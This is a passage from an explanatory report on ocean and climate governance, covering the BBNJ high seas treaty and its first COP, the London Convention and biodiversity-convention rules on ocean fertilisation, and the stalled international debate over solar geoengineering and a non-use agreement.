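Drafters tried to make it easy for states that reject UNCLOS to join the agreement. One article provides that the agreement does not change these states' legal position towards UNCLOS. Türkiye has relied on this article in a declaration, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, that the agreement does not affect its status as a non-party to UNCLOS.

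### Who has joined

IISD (2026), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, counted 83 parties on the day the treaty entered into force and 89 by May. Six states, including Germany, Canada and Australia, joined during the General Assembly's September meetings and brought the total to 100, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). The Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, does not count the European Union, so UN totals can be one higher.

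The latest precise figure is 104 parties, reported in late October by allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* (2026). Nigeria has since deposited its ratification, and Daily Maverick's *SA risks being benched as world decides who controls the high seas* (2026) forecast 110 or more parties at the first COP.

That meeting will take place in New York from 11 to 22 January 2027. Membership begins 30 days after a state deposits its papers, so a state must deposit them by 12 December 2026 to vote from the opening day. At the beginning of December, South Africa and Peru, which had both signed on 9 June 2025, looked likely to miss that date, though neither government opposes the treaty. South Africa's cabinet held the treaty for more than a year before sending it to parliament, and a member of the committee that must now consider it told Daily Maverick that nobody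 had explained the delay. Peru's Senate had yet to debate the treaty.

### Preparing the first COP

A preparatory commission met three times between April 2025 and April 2026 to draft rules of procedure, financial rules and terms of reference for the treaty's committees. It did not agree on whether the first COP could elect the members of the Scientific and Technical Body. This could matter a good deal, because that body has to review every proposal for a protected area. If the election is postponed to the second COP, the first protected area will be delayed too. According to LSE, the treaty also does not specify who will manage a protected area once it exists.

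The most prominent dispute is over where to put the secretariat. China has offered Xiamen, with a free 15-storey building and $3 million for the fund that helps poorer countries attend meetings, according to allAfrica's *Accord sur la «Biodiversity Beyond National Jurisdiction»* (2026). Chile and Belgium merged their competing bids on 6 November. Under the joint bid, the secretariat would go to Valparaíso, while Brussels would house the Clearing-House Mechanism and host committee meetings, according to Reuters' *Chile, Belgium join forces in bid to host UN biodiversity secretariat* (2026).

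According to Global Times' *Chinese FM criticizes Belgium-Chile joint bid for BBNJ secretariat* (2026), China's foreign ministry objected that the treaty requires the secretariat to run the database, and that two countries were bundling decisions that belong to the whole COP. The ministry also claimed that most parties support Xiamen, which nobody can check before the vote. The Trump administration endorsed Chile and Belgium on 24 November, according to the organisers of a meeting that La República covered. Beijing replied that a state outside the treaty has no say.

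If the parties cannot reach consensus, they will vote by secret ballot, and the winning bid will need a two-thirds majority. Both bids may struggle to reach that. African states made up 22 of the 104 parties in October, and both sides have been seeking their support.

The contest over the secretariat matters because the secretariat will publish proposals, run the database of genetic collections and prepare every COP. It has no power to create reserves. A dispute that occupies much of a two-week meeting will also leave less time for the committees.

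### Patient coalition-building or a weak owner

Rena Lee called the treaty's entry into force "a monument to multilateralism", and there is a good argument for that description. No disaster forced governments to act, no industry stood to gain as CFC makers had from selling substitutes, and few voters had heard of the subject. Even so, the working group kept the issue under discussion for a decade, the package gave both rich and poor countries a reason to keep negotiating, and the 2015 deadline prevented another postponement.

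The General Assembly deserves more credit than it usually gets for moving the subject from a working group that could only recommend to a conference that could vote. Nobody has done that for space debris. The process could apparently have been faster, since seven years passed before the package was agreed and the pandemic later added a delay of about two years.

Critics argue that governments reached agreement by including the "does not undermine" clause, which left responsibility for the main threat with the bodies that had failed to control it. They also object to the opt-out and to a compliance committee that can only help and advise. A former president of Seychelles, who supports the treaty, warns in allAfrica's *The BBNJ Agreement* that "a treaty on paper will not restore depleted marine life."

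The usual defence of the clause protecting existing bodies is that the fishing states would have stayed out of a stronger treaty. This is plausible, but the evidence only partly supports it. China, which has the world's largest distant-water fleet, joined. Russia pressed hard for the clause, got it, and rejected the treaty anyway. Because the UN General Assembly conceded the point in 2015, before drafting began, nobody found out how many states would have accepted a conference of the parties with power over fishing.

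The hazard now meets the test of explicit responsibility, because one body has the task of conserving life on the high seas as a whole. Unlike WHO on antibiotics, that body can adopt binding decisions by vote. It is weak only on subjects that other bodies already govern, where it can do little more than WHO can. The critics are therefore right about fishing, at least for now, but much less right about activities that have no regulator yet, which may grow fastest.

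The limit will be hard to change through the courts. The COP may ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea whether a proposal conforms to the treaty, but it may not ask about matters within the competence of other bodies. By January 2031, five years after the treaty entered into force, the COP must review how well the treaty works, and it could try to strengthen it then.

Before that, the ridges off Chile and Peru will probably be a test of how much effect a COP recommendation has. A reserve there would need the South Pacific fisheries body to restrict fishing. Peru, which catches a great deal of squid, has a vote in that body but so far has none in the COP.

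## Ocean fertilisation and the first geoengineering rules, 2007 to 2013

In 2007, a year after the UN working group on the high seas first met, companies announced plans to add nutrients to the open ocean and sell the result as a climate service. No body had a general mandate over the high seas that allowed it to stop them. Governments instead responded through two treaties with partial mandates, the London Convention (with its 1996 Protocol), which deals with dumping at sea, and the Convention on Biological Diversity. The rules they adopted were the first that governments wrote for geoengineering as a way of limiting climate change.

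### How fertilisation works

Phytoplankton, which are microscopic marine algae, take up carbon dioxide as they grow. In much of the Southern Ocean and the North Pacific they have plenty of nitrogen and phosphorus but run short of iron. In 1990 the American oceanographer John Martin proposed that adding iron there would set off large blooms. Some of the dead algae would sink and carry carbon into deep water, where it could stay for centuries. An algal cell needs only a trace of iron, so in theory one tonne of iron could draw down many thousands of tonnes of carbon, which made the idea attractive to anyone hoping to sell carbon credits.

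Scientists tested iron fertilisation in about a dozen experiments between 1993 and 2005. Iron does produce blooms, but extra carbon does not generally reach the deep ocean, according to *Geoengineering*, a chapter by Blackford, Alemu and colleagues in the UN's world ocean assessment. Animals and bacteria consume most of a bloom near the surface and release the carbon again. *Geoengineering* also warns that a bloom uses up other nutrients that currents would have carried elsewhere, and that its decay lowers oxygen in deeper water, so a project could harm tropical fisheries thousands of kilometres away. A fishing community would have great difficulty proving the connection.

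### The plans of 2007

Planktos, a Californian company, proposed to spread up to 100 tonnes of iron over about 10,000 square kilometres of the Pacific west of the Galápagos Islands. An Australian company hoped to do something similar with urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, in the Sulu Sea off the Philippines. American officials warned the other London parties that Planktos might avoid US dumping law by using a ship registered abroad.

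In June 2007, the London treaties' scientific advisers issued a statement of concern that nobody knew enough about the effectiveness or side effects of iron fertilisation to justify large operations. The governments endorsed the statement that November. Planktos ran short of money and gave up early the next year, so no rule was needed to stop it.

### Reading fertilisation into a dumping treaty

The parties to the London Convention and Protocol had to decide whether the treaties covered ocean fertilisation. Both treaties exempt matter placed in the sea for a purpose other than disposal, provided that the placement does not conflict with their aims, and this exemption seemed to apply to fertilisation.

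In October 2008 the parties adopted a resolution that relied on the proviso. It treated legitimate scientific research as placement for a purpose other than disposal, which kept research outside the ban on dumping. It declared all other fertilisation contrary to the treaties' aims, so the exemption did not cover it, and concluded that it "should not be allowed".

A company might still have tried to get round this by arguing that iron was inert geological matter, one of the few materials that the Protocol lets governments license for dumping. Boettcher and Kim (2021) recount in *Arguments and architectures* that the parties asked their scientific advisers, who answered that iron should not count.

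All this took about sixteen months from the first statement, without amending either treaty. The parties moved this quickly by giving up legal force. IMO's web page *Marine geoengineering* describes their 2008 resolutions as a ban, but Blackford and colleagues correctly call the joint resolution non-binding. The joint resolution records how the parties agreed to read their treaties, and a national court could read them differently.

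An assessment framework followed in 2010 to help governments tell research from business. An official first checks whether a project would add to scientific knowledge, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether anyone would gain financially from it directly. If it passes, the official assesses the site, the likely effects and the monitoring plans. The national government still makes the decision.

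### The biodiversity convention's two decisions

In May 2008, five months before the London resolution, the biodiversity convention's COP asked governments to ensure that nobody fertilised the ocean until there was adequate science and a global system of control. Bruggink (2024), in *Emerging Anticipatory Governance of Solar Geoengineering*, a master's thesis at Wageningen University, calls this an implicit moratorium. The decision exempted small studies, but only in coastal waters. Oceanographers complained that this made little sense, because coastal waters usually get enough iron from the land.

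The decision had no legal force, but within a year it had delayed a project that depended on public money and government goodwill. In January 2009 a German research ship was on its way to the Southern Ocean for an iron experiment with Indian scientists when Germany's environment ministry objected, citing the decision. The research ministry suspended the experiment and let it go ahead only after independent reviews.

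In October 2010, in Nagoya, Japan, the parties widened the restriction from fertilisation to geoengineering in general. Decision X/33 invites governments to ensure that "no climate-related geo-engineering activities that may affect biodiversity take place". The restriction applies in the absence of "science based, global, transparent and effective control and regulatory mechanisms", and until there is "an adequate scientific basis on which to justify such activities" and proper consideration of the environmental, social, economic and cultural risks. It covers adding particles to the stratosphere as well as iron to the sea. A footnote gave a tentative definition of geoengineering, which Bruggink believes was the first that states had agreed at a COP.

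The exception covers "small scale scientific research studies that would be conducted in a controlled setting". Researchers must need specific data, assess the environmental impact thoroughly beforehand, and respect the convention's rule against damaging other countries or areas beyond national jurisdiction. Some delegates had wanted to allow small studies inside a country's own territory without these conditions, and they settled on the wording "controlled setting".

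The decision defines neither "small scale" nor "controlled setting". A laboratory tank is clearly a controlled setting. An iron patch in the open ocean drifts and stretches with the currents, so it is hard to call controlled, although a scientist could argue that constant measurement makes it controlled enough.

Lawyers also disagree about whether X/33 is a moratorium, and Bruggink found that their answers tend to follow their views on research. Scholars who want to permit research under supervision stress that the text only "invites" governments to consider guidance and that a COP cannot make binding law on its own. Some also say that the delegates knew little about geoengineering and negotiated in haste. Those who want tighter restrictions often call the decision a de facto moratorium, because nearly every state agreed to it and no global system of control exists.

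The first group has the better legal argument. Even Ruddigkeit and colleagues, who think existing treaties already leave little room for solar geoengineering, accept that X/33 does not directly bind states. But the parties reaffirmed it in 2012, 2016 and 2024, so a government that ignored it would have to explain why it had abandoned a position it had repeatedly accepted.

### The release off western Canada

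In July 2012 a fishing boat spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific, some 200 nautical miles west of the Haida Gwaii islands. The Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation organised the release with more than two million dollars from the village of Old Massett. It hoped the resulting plankton bloom would feed young salmon and that it could sell carbon credits. Its chief scientist was Russ George, who had run Planktos. Satellites showed a bloom covering roughly 10,000 square kilometres.

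Canada was a party to the biodiversity convention, the London Convention and the Protocol. None of these treaties prevented the release, which became widely known only when newspapers reported it in October. The company had no dumping permit and said it did not need one. It also claimed that several government departments had known of its plans.

The London rules shaped the response to the project. The parties to the London treaties met within weeks of the newspaper reports and expressed grave concern, and Canada had to answer to them. Canada's environment department investigated under the law that implements the treaties and searched the company's offices in March 2013. The 2008 resolution made the case fairly simple to judge, since a project meant to increase salmon numbers and sell credits was hard to present as pure research. But the company is not known to have faced charges.

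X/33 fitted the case less well because it covers "climate-related" activities, and the company could say that it was feeding fish. The 2008 biodiversity decision applied to fertilisation for any purpose, but that convention has no permits or inspectors. Its parties were meeting in Hyderabad, India, when the story broke, and could do little more than reaffirm their position.

The German and Canadian cases suggest that people are more likely to obey soft law when they need official approval to act. The German scientists needed their ministry's approval and waited for it, while the Canadian company had private money and a boat and could act before any official intervened.

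### The amendment of 2013

On 18 October 2013 the parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment that would make the rules binding and add a new article 6bis and two annexes. It defines marine geoengineering as a deliberate intervention in the marine environment that manipulates natural processes and could cause harm, "especially where those effects may be widespread, long-lasting or severe". The definition includes climate projects but does not require a climate purpose, so a project meant to increase salmon numbers would not be exempt.

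1. The parties list an activity in annex 4. The entry specifies whether governments may permit any form of it. So far the annex lists only ocean fertilisation, and only legitimate research can get a permit.
2. Each party must forbid the placement of matter in the sea from ships, aircraft, platforms or other structures for a listed activity, unless the entry allows a permit.
3. Anyone who wants a permit submits the project to the national authority, which assesses it under annex 5 and any specific framework for that activity, such as the one from 2010.
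4. The authority may issue the permit only if the project would prevent pollution or reduce it to a minimum, and would not conflict with the Protocol's aims. The permit sets conditions for monitoring and reporting.

The new article controls only the activities listed in annex 4, though a government might still treat an unlisted activity as dumping. IMO's web page is therefore misleading when it calls the annex a "positive list" of methods proven safe.

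The amendment has not entered into force because too few states have accepted it. It needs acceptance by two-thirds of the Protocol's parties. The latest count, in OSPAR's *Feeder Report 2026* (2026), is nine acceptances among 56 parties, 29 short of the 38 required. The United Kingdom was the first to accept, in 2016. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) counted six acceptances in January 2025, and Australia, Croatia and Denmark have accepted since. At three acceptances a year, the amendment would need about another ten years, and at the average rate since 2013, about forty. Canada has not accepted it. Even if it enters into force, the amendment would bind only the states that accept it, as University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol* explains of a similar amendment.

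The parties can amend the same treaty much faster when they change only an existing annex. In November 2006 they added carbon dioxide to the list of materials that governments may license for storage under the seabed, and the change took effect 100 days later. The Protocol applies annex changes to every party that does not object in time, whereas a new article needs each government to accept it actively. The parties could add further activities to annex 4 by the quicker route, but only once article 6bis is in force.

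Governments are under little pressure to accept the 2013 geoengineering amendment. They can already follow the 2008 resolution without ratifying anything, and no company is waiting for the amendment. The 2009 amendment on exporting carbon dioxide for storage also has too few acceptances to enter into force, but countries with storage projects wanted it, and in 2019 the parties agreed that states could apply it provisionally. They have made no such agreement for the geoengineering amendment.

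Some governments are waiting for one another. Australia has amended its dumping law, but the change will take effect only when the London Protocol amendment enters into force, according to Blackford and colleagues. The Netherlands adopted its own act in 2018 without waiting, and Germany has prohibited all marine geoengineering except research on fertilisation.

Columbia Law School reports that the parties disagree on whether commercial carbon removal at sea is appropriate, which is probably another obstacle. Annex 5 bars direct financial gain from an experiment. According to the IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, from the parties' 2025 meeting, they were still trying to agree on what this rule means and had drawn up a plan to win more ratifications.

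Governments adopted a non-binding text on ocean fertilisation in 2007 and a binding one in 2013, but the binding text was still not in force in 2026. It is also hard to attribute any measured effect to these texts. Large releases of iron have not become common, but disappointing experiments and a shortage of investors could explain that even without the rules.

### How far a mandate stretches

Boettcher and Kim attribute the two treaties' different responses to their mandates and habits. The London parties dealt only with pollution from dumping and were used to weighing risks case by case on scientific advice, so they introduced permits for one technique. The biodiversity convention had a broad subject and a strong tradition of precaution, so its parties adopted a general restriction on every technique.

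The London record suggests that a body can extend its mandate quickly, but only to the part of a hazard that touches its subject. Since 2022 the parties have been evaluating marine cloud brightening, in which ships would spray sea salt to make low clouds reflect more sunlight. They could not evaluate particles released from aircraft to stay in the stratosphere, although the aim is the same.

The London treaties also leave out some activities in the sea itself, because they cover matter from ships, aircraft and structures at sea but not matter released through a pipe from the shore. OSPAR describes a trial in Cornwall, England, in which a company used wastewater infrastructure to add alkaline material to coastal water so that the water would absorb more carbon dioxide. British regulators oversaw the work under domestic rules, and the company withdrew its proposal for a further trial after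 local opposition.

Decision X/33 is the exception because it covered the whole field of geoengineering. The biodiversity convention's parties could do this because its subject is so broad that nearly any geoengineering project touches it. They reached agreement only by inviting governments to act rather than requiring them to. With a permit system, they would have had to settle what counts as small, controlled or harmful, and consensus would have been much harder to reach.

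The London parties have meanwhile continued to issue guidance. PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026) reports that on 5–9 October 2026 they adopted research frameworks for fertilisation, adding alkaline substances, and sinking plant matter to store its carbon. The frameworks help governments judge proposals but do not authorise commercial projects. OSPAR reports that more than fifty start-ups were working on marine carbon removal by 2025, and some were selling credits in advance. None of the three frameworks covers marine methods that reflect sunlight, although a draft for one such method was in preparation in 2025.

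## Solar geoengineering, 2013 to 2026

The 2013 amendment to the London Protocol covers matter that ships, aircraft or platforms place in the sea. Governments have no comparable agreement on particles that aircraft would release at an altitude of 20 kilometres. They have twice tried and failed to agree on a joint study of solar geoengineering, while companies have begun to develop the technology with private money.

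### Imitating a volcano

Stratospheric aerosol injection copies the effect of a large volcanic eruption. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the planet was about half a degree cooler the following year. The gas turns into reflective droplets of sulphuric acid, which winds carry around the world. No rain falls at that height to wash them out, so they last for a year or two. An operator would have to keep replacing them to maintain the cooling.

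Solar geoengineering would start cooling the planet within months, according to Lazard (2026) in *Planetary Power*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace collection. Climate models consistently project this, but for some regions they differ on whether rainfall would increase or decrease. Better models would remove only part of this uncertainty, because the climate also fluctuates by chance.

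In 2018 Wake Smith of Yale and Gernot Wagner, then at Harvard, estimated what it would cost to halve the rate of warming. They put the preparations, including a new type of aircraft, at about $3.5 billion, and the flights at an average of $2.25 billion a year for the first 15 years. Dozens of governments spend more than that on their armed forces. A large company or a very rich individual could also afford it, but would still need runways and a government willing to let the fleet take off every day. The estimate leaves out the cost of monitoring the effects and compensating anyone they harm.

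### The free driver

Countries that cut their emissions pay for the cuts but share the benefit with everyone, so each is tempted to do too little and free-ride on the others. The American economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2015 that solar geoengineering creates the opposite temptation, to do too much. It is so cheap that one country could do it alone, and the others could not opt out of the result. He called a country that did so a "free driver".

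Suppose five countries want different amounts of cooling. Each would lose $100 billion a year for every degree of cooling below the amount it wants, and $300 billion a year for every degree above it, because too much cooling dries out its farms.

| Country | Cooling it wants | Loss with no cooling | Loss at 0.2 °C | Loss at 1.3 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | $0 | $60bn | $390bn |
| B | 0.2 °C | $20bn | $0 | $330bn |
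| C | 0.4 °C | $40bn | $20bn | $270bn |
| D | 0.6 °C | $60bn | $40bn | $210bn |
| E | 1.3 °C | $130bn | $110bn | $0 |
| Total | | $250bn | $230bn | $1,200bn |

Each country adds particles as long as the cooling is less than it wants, and none can remove them. If D sprays until the cooling reaches 0.6 °C, E still gains $70 billion a year by spending a few billion dollars on flights to reach 1.3 °C. The cooling therefore reaches 1.3 °C whatever the other four countries prefer, and the group's losses are almost five times what they would have been without geoengineering.

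Weitzman's remedy was to put each increase in cooling to a vote and require more than a simple majority. In the example, another tenth of a degree saves $10 billion for every country that wants more and costs $30 billion for every country that has enough, so the increase helps the group only if more than three-quarters of the countries want it. Four of the five want to go from zero to 0.2 °C, so that increase passes. Only three want to go further, so cooling stops at 0.2 °C, where the total loss is lowest. The group should require a larger majority when the harm from too much cooling is greater relative to the harm from too little.

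The vote works only if E respects it, and E would lose $110 billion a year by doing so. Weitzman's scheme needs a body with the power to stop E, and no such body exists for solar geoengineering.

The argument probably overstates how freely a small country could act. Smith and Wagner's programme would make about 4,000 flights in its first year and 60,000 in its fifteenth, so nobody could hide it. Other governments would have years to impose sanctions, threaten the aircraft or, in theory, release warming gases to cancel the effect. A great power, or a country protected by one, could more easily ignore these measures. It might also win sympathy, for example after a run of lethal heatwaves.

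### What two conventions leave open

The UN climate convention is the obvious forum for a decision about the planet's temperature, but its objective concerns greenhouse gases. The Paris Agreement of 2015 added a goal of holding warming well below 2 °C and trying to limit it to 1.5 °C. A government might claim that reflecting sunlight serves that goal, but the agreement's working provisions do not support the claim. Under them, countries pledge to reduce emissions and aim to balance what they emit with what forests and other sinks remove. Spraying particles neither reduces emissions nor removes greenhouse gases, so a country could not count it towards its pledge.

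University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarises an article in the journal Earth System Governance in which a group of legal, social and natural scientists goes further. They point out that the parties have adopted a definition from the IPCC, the climate science panel, under which limiting warming to 1.5 °C means exceeding it briefly or not at all. On this reading, a country that lets warming run far past 1.5 °C and then cools the planet has failed to meet the goal. But the convention gives its COP no power to stop the spraying flights.

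The COP is also an unpromising place to seek that power. Its members have never agreed on voting rules, so they need consensus, and in November 2026 they ended their meeting in Antalya, Turkey, without agreeing on its main decision.

The biodiversity convention's decision X/33 remains the only global text that restricts the whole field. It was the first non-binding text, adopted in 2010, four years after the chemist Paul Crutzen brought solar geoengineering to wide notice with an article calling for research into it. By 2026 there was still no binding text.

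The convention's parties have since mostly repeated themselves. Their 2016 text noted the need for more cross-disciplinary research into how geoengineering affects biodiversity. Campaigners welcomed the 2024 text from Cali, Colombia, because it urged governments to implement X/33, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering decision one of a small number of positives* (2024).

A separate Cali decision, on marine life, recalled X/33 in a passage about coral bleaching. The campaign organisation ETC Group (2024) took this as a warning to scientists who want to protect reefs by brightening the clouds above them. Neither decision set up a permit system or defined "small scale" research.

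The parties met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026 and adopted nearly 50 decisions. The CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists marine life, synthetic biology and invasive species among the scientific subjects, but not geoengineering. One of the decisions may still mention it.

### Three sessions in Nairobi

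The UN Environment Assembly (UNEA), which directs UNEP, is open to all UN members and normally meets every two years in Nairobi. Any country can propose a resolution. Because the assembly tries to decide by consensus, sponsors usually withdraw a draft if serious disagreement remains.

In 2019 Switzerland proposed that UNEP assess the science and possible governance of "climate altering techniques", which covered both carbon removal and the reflection of sunlight. Duncan McLaren and Olaf Corry, two academics who watched the talks, give the fullest account of what followed in *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN*. They say the United States and Saudi Arabia wanted the IPCC to do the assessment and wanted the two kinds of technique kept apart. The United States also resisted attempts by the European Union and Bolivia to stress precaution and to allow evidence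 from outside the natural sciences. Switzerland offered a shorter draft that met many of the objections, then gave up on the proposal.

UNEP went ahead with an expert review anyway, under its general mandate to keep the environment under review, and published it in 2023. The review lacked the political backing a resolution would have given it. In August that year Africa's environment ministers called for a global mechanism to ensure the "non-use" of solar geoengineering, so many governments had already taken a position by the next attempt at a resolution.

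Switzerland, joined by Monaco, submitted a new draft in December 2023, according to Malay Mail (2024). It dealt only with sunlight reflection and asked UNEP to convene an expert group to report on possible applications, risks and ethics. The assembly discussed it in February 2024.

The United States, again with Saudi Arabia and now also Japan, wanted a research programme linked to the WMO to do the work. American negotiators called it premature to study governance, security or social effects before the scientific results were available. African governments objected because they wanted the resolution to recognise their ministers' call for non-use and to collect existing information about the risks, without implying approval of new experiments. Pakistan, Fiji and Vanuatu, all highly exposed to climate change, broadly agreed with them.

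The Swiss cut the proposal down repeatedly, until UNEP would only have written a paper, in cooperation with the WMO, on options for setting up a repository of existing information. African states rejected the WMO's involvement and a reference to solar geoengineering "activities", which seemed to accept that these would continue. The United States opposed collecting submissions from governments before scientists had supplied neutral information. Switzerland withdrew the draft on 29 February, and Schonhardt (2024), in *Solar geoengineering proposal withdrawn at UN summit*, reported that a significant number of countries had opposed it.

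States usually find assessment the easiest task to hand to an international body, but in this case they could not agree even on a paper about a filing system. They disagreed about who should assess the technology because that choice would largely determine which questions the assessment covered. The United States expected climate scientists to assess whether spraying lowers the temperature, while African delegates also wanted someone to examine who would control the spraying.

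McLaren and Corry suggest in *The global conversation about solar geoengineering just changed* that the United States wanted to keep its options open. One delegate told them that Washington believed it had a technological lead. But American officials may have trusted the WMO's scientists more than UNEP's. China and Russia mostly stayed out of the argument, while India supported the original plan to gather knowledge. None of the three actively supported a reference to non-use.

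Nobody tabled a draft on solar geoengineering for the next session, in December 2025. Hassan and Thompson (2025), in *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM*, describe many discussions in corridors and side events but no decision. The Council of the EU's *Assessment of UNEA-7* lists the drafts that governments put forward, of which the assembly adopted 11 as resolutions and sponsors withdrew four. Governments had trouble agreeing even on familiar subjects, and for the first time they did not adopt the summary of UNEP's main report on the state of the environment. After two failures, a third sponsor of a draft on solar geoengineering would have had little reason to expect success.

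### Balloons, patents and public money

In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, launched weather balloons from Baja California in Mexico, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide. It had no scientific programme and did not ask for permission. It then sold "cooling credits" at $10 a gram. The quantity was far too small to affect the climate, and the company did not know whether the first balloons had reached the stratosphere.

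Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments, citing the lack of notice and consent as well as the biodiversity convention. In Nairobi the next year, its delegates called the launches a violation of sovereignty, according to McLaren and Corry. The company moved its launches to the United States, where a 1971 law requires anyone who modifies the weather to report it to the government but does not require a permit. In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded details of the company's operations.

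Harvard scientists, by contrast, had an advisory committee and planned a careful test, a balloon flight over northern Sweden in 2021 that would at first release no particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected. The committee recommended postponing the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024 without a launch. As with the iron releases in the ocean, researchers who depended on official and public approval stopped, while a private group that did not seek it went ahead.

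Stardust Solutions, which former Israeli government physicists founded in 2023, is a more serious commercial effort. By October 2025 it had raised about $75 million from investors, mostly in a single round led by the American fund Lowercarbon Capital, to develop its own reflective particle and the equipment to release it. The founders say they would deploy the system only if governments asked them to. Investors will earn a return only if a government asks, so the company has an interest in persuading one. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to supervise private companies in orbit, but no treaty requires them to do so in the stratosphere.

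Public funding is comparable in size. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £56.8 million on a programme that includes small outdoor experiments and governance studies. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that in two of the governance studies, led by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, negotiations focused more on sovereignty and strategic rivalry than on the climate, and participants often overlooked the scientific experts.

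Some American states have banned the release of substances meant to affect the weather or sunlight. Tennessee did so in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025, with Florida making it a felony. Support for these laws came partly from people who believe that ordinary aircraft trails are secret chemical spraying. Florida's ban can stop a company from releasing particles in the state, but particles released elsewhere would still spread over it.

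### Governments' positions at the end of 2026

On 21 April 2026 the European Union's member states called for a moratorium on deploying solar geoengineering that would reinforce the biodiversity convention's decision, according to Church (2026), in *Recenti sviluppi della geoingegneria evidenziano i pericoli della normalizzazione*. Church runs the geoengineering campaign at the Center for International Environmental Law and wants the EU to adopt permanent non-use instead. On 12 May UNEP published a working paper that found solar geoengineering was not currently a viable response to climate change but favoured continued research under globally coordinated oversight.

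Some officials seem less hostile in private. *Derrière les portes closes, la politique de géo-ingénierie solaire se déplace* (Hiar, 2026) quotes two former government insiders who say American and European policymakers see the technology as a possible tool but will not yet say so publicly. In October, more than 250 people attended a three-day meeting on climate intervention in Reykjavik. *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026) describes the field as becoming more public but still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

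No government is known to be planning deployment. At the end of 2026 there was no treaty on solar geoengineering, no body to approve or refuse it, and no agreed international assessment. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) presents officials with four scenarios, set in 2036, in which they might have to decide about aerosol injection anyway.

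### Whether the law has a gap

Ruddigkeit and colleagues dispute the common view that solar geoengineering falls into a legal gap. They listed the harms it could cause in five areas (the ozone layer, weather and climate, biodiversity, security and human rights). They then looked for treaties and bodies whose duties extended to each, rather than searching the treaties for rules about the technology itself. They also examined what some of those bodies had done in practice.

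Ruddigkeit and colleagues found relevant law in every area they examined. The ozone treaties, for instance, require states not only to protect the ozone layer but also to cooperate in research on activities that may affect it and exchange information about relevant laws and patents, which could make a company like Stardust of interest to the ozone secretariat. An advisory committee to the UN Human Rights Council concluded in 2023 that developing such technologies would be inconsistent with the protective standards of human rights law. Ruddigkeit and colleagues therefore see existing law as a better basis for refusing deployment than for approving it.

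This corrects the claim that no rules govern the stratosphere. A country that had lost its rains could cite many of the rules on the map. The map is less useful before any harm occurs, because it starts from impacts. Make Sunsets' balloons had no measurable effect on ozone, rainfall or wildlife, so hardly any of the rules applied to them. Hardly any apply to designing an aircraft or patenting a particle either. By the time the impacts are large enough for the treaties to apply, the free driver will already have a fleet of aircraft.

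The five areas also leave out how much to cool the world, the decision at the centre of Weitzman's argument. The regimes the article discusses do not include the climate convention, whose parties have at least agreed on a temperature goal. Ruddigkeit and colleagues leave open whether the bodies on their map could coordinate.

### A ban or supervised research

In January 2022 a group of academics proposed that governments rule the technology out. Hundreds of researchers have signed the open letter for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, under which governments would promise to:

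- give no public money to developing the technology
- ban outdoor experiments
- grant no patents on it
- refuse to deploy it, even if others have developed it
- oppose treating it as a policy option in international institutions

The letter's proposal would not affect general climate and atmospheric research, including computer climate models. Heatmap News therefore describes the letter too broadly as a call to end public funding for solar geoengineering research.

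Supporters argue that nobody can safely obtain the most important evidence. A small test can show how particles behave in a plume, but only full-scale use over many years would show what happens to the monsoon, and by then people would be living with the results. The article that University of Amsterdam summarises bases its legal case on this point. Precaution normally restrains an activity until evidence shows that the risks are acceptable. If getting that evidence would impose the same risks, precaution requires states to leave the technology alone. Aarti Gupta co-wrote that article and worked on Ruddigkeit and colleagues' map of the treaties, and the two pieces support each other.

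The political case for non-use is at least as strong. Spraying would hide warming without removing its cause, which would make it easier for oil producers and their customers to delay cutting emissions. The world would depend on the flights for decades or longer, through wars and changes of government, because stopping suddenly would bring back the hidden warming within a few years. The parties to the Antarctic Treaty set a precedent for ruling out an activity before anyone has started it when they agreed in 1991 to ban mining there.

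The case for supervised research begins with governments' failure to cut emissions fast enough. The draft decision in Antalya acknowledged that warming would probably pass 1.5 °C within a few years. Climate models suggest that a moderate amount of cooling could reduce the overall risks, though McLaren and Corry caution that the models leave out the politics. Advocates of research think that if millions of people may die from extreme heat, it would be wrong to refuse to find out whether a partial remedy exists. Research could also rule options out, for example if a laboratory study or a small release showed that a promising particle destroys ozone.

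Activists and young people in Nairobi told Hassan and Thompson, who work for an organisation that promotes deliberation on solar geoengineering, that ignorance would leave poorer countries vulnerable. One said, "Not talking about it doesn't stop it from being decided somewhere else." A government with no experts of its own could not check a free driver's claim that the flights had not caused the country's drought. At the 2024 session Brazil asked for money to build research capacity in developing countries, and several of them supported the request. The African group later opposed it, as did the United States, for different reasons.

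The two sides disagree mainly about what research leads to. Supporters of non-use expect it to produce careers, patents and companies that create pressure for deployment. Advocates of research reply that a ban would bind the governments least likely to spray and leave the work to militaries and private firms. The record is too short to show which side is right. The Harvard project never flew, which might show either that open research can restrain itself or that public opposition stops it. Stardust raised its money when there was neither an international research programme nor a ban on patents.

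A non-use rule would be easier to add to the existing treaties because refusing to spray conflicts with none of them. Someone would still have to watch for breaches, and the state most likely to deploy would be one that had not joined. Supporters of non-use can reasonably answer that a clear rule would discourage such a state from deploying by turning a disputed climate policy into an open violation. Supervised research needs an international body much sooner than non-use does, to judge experiments and publish the results.

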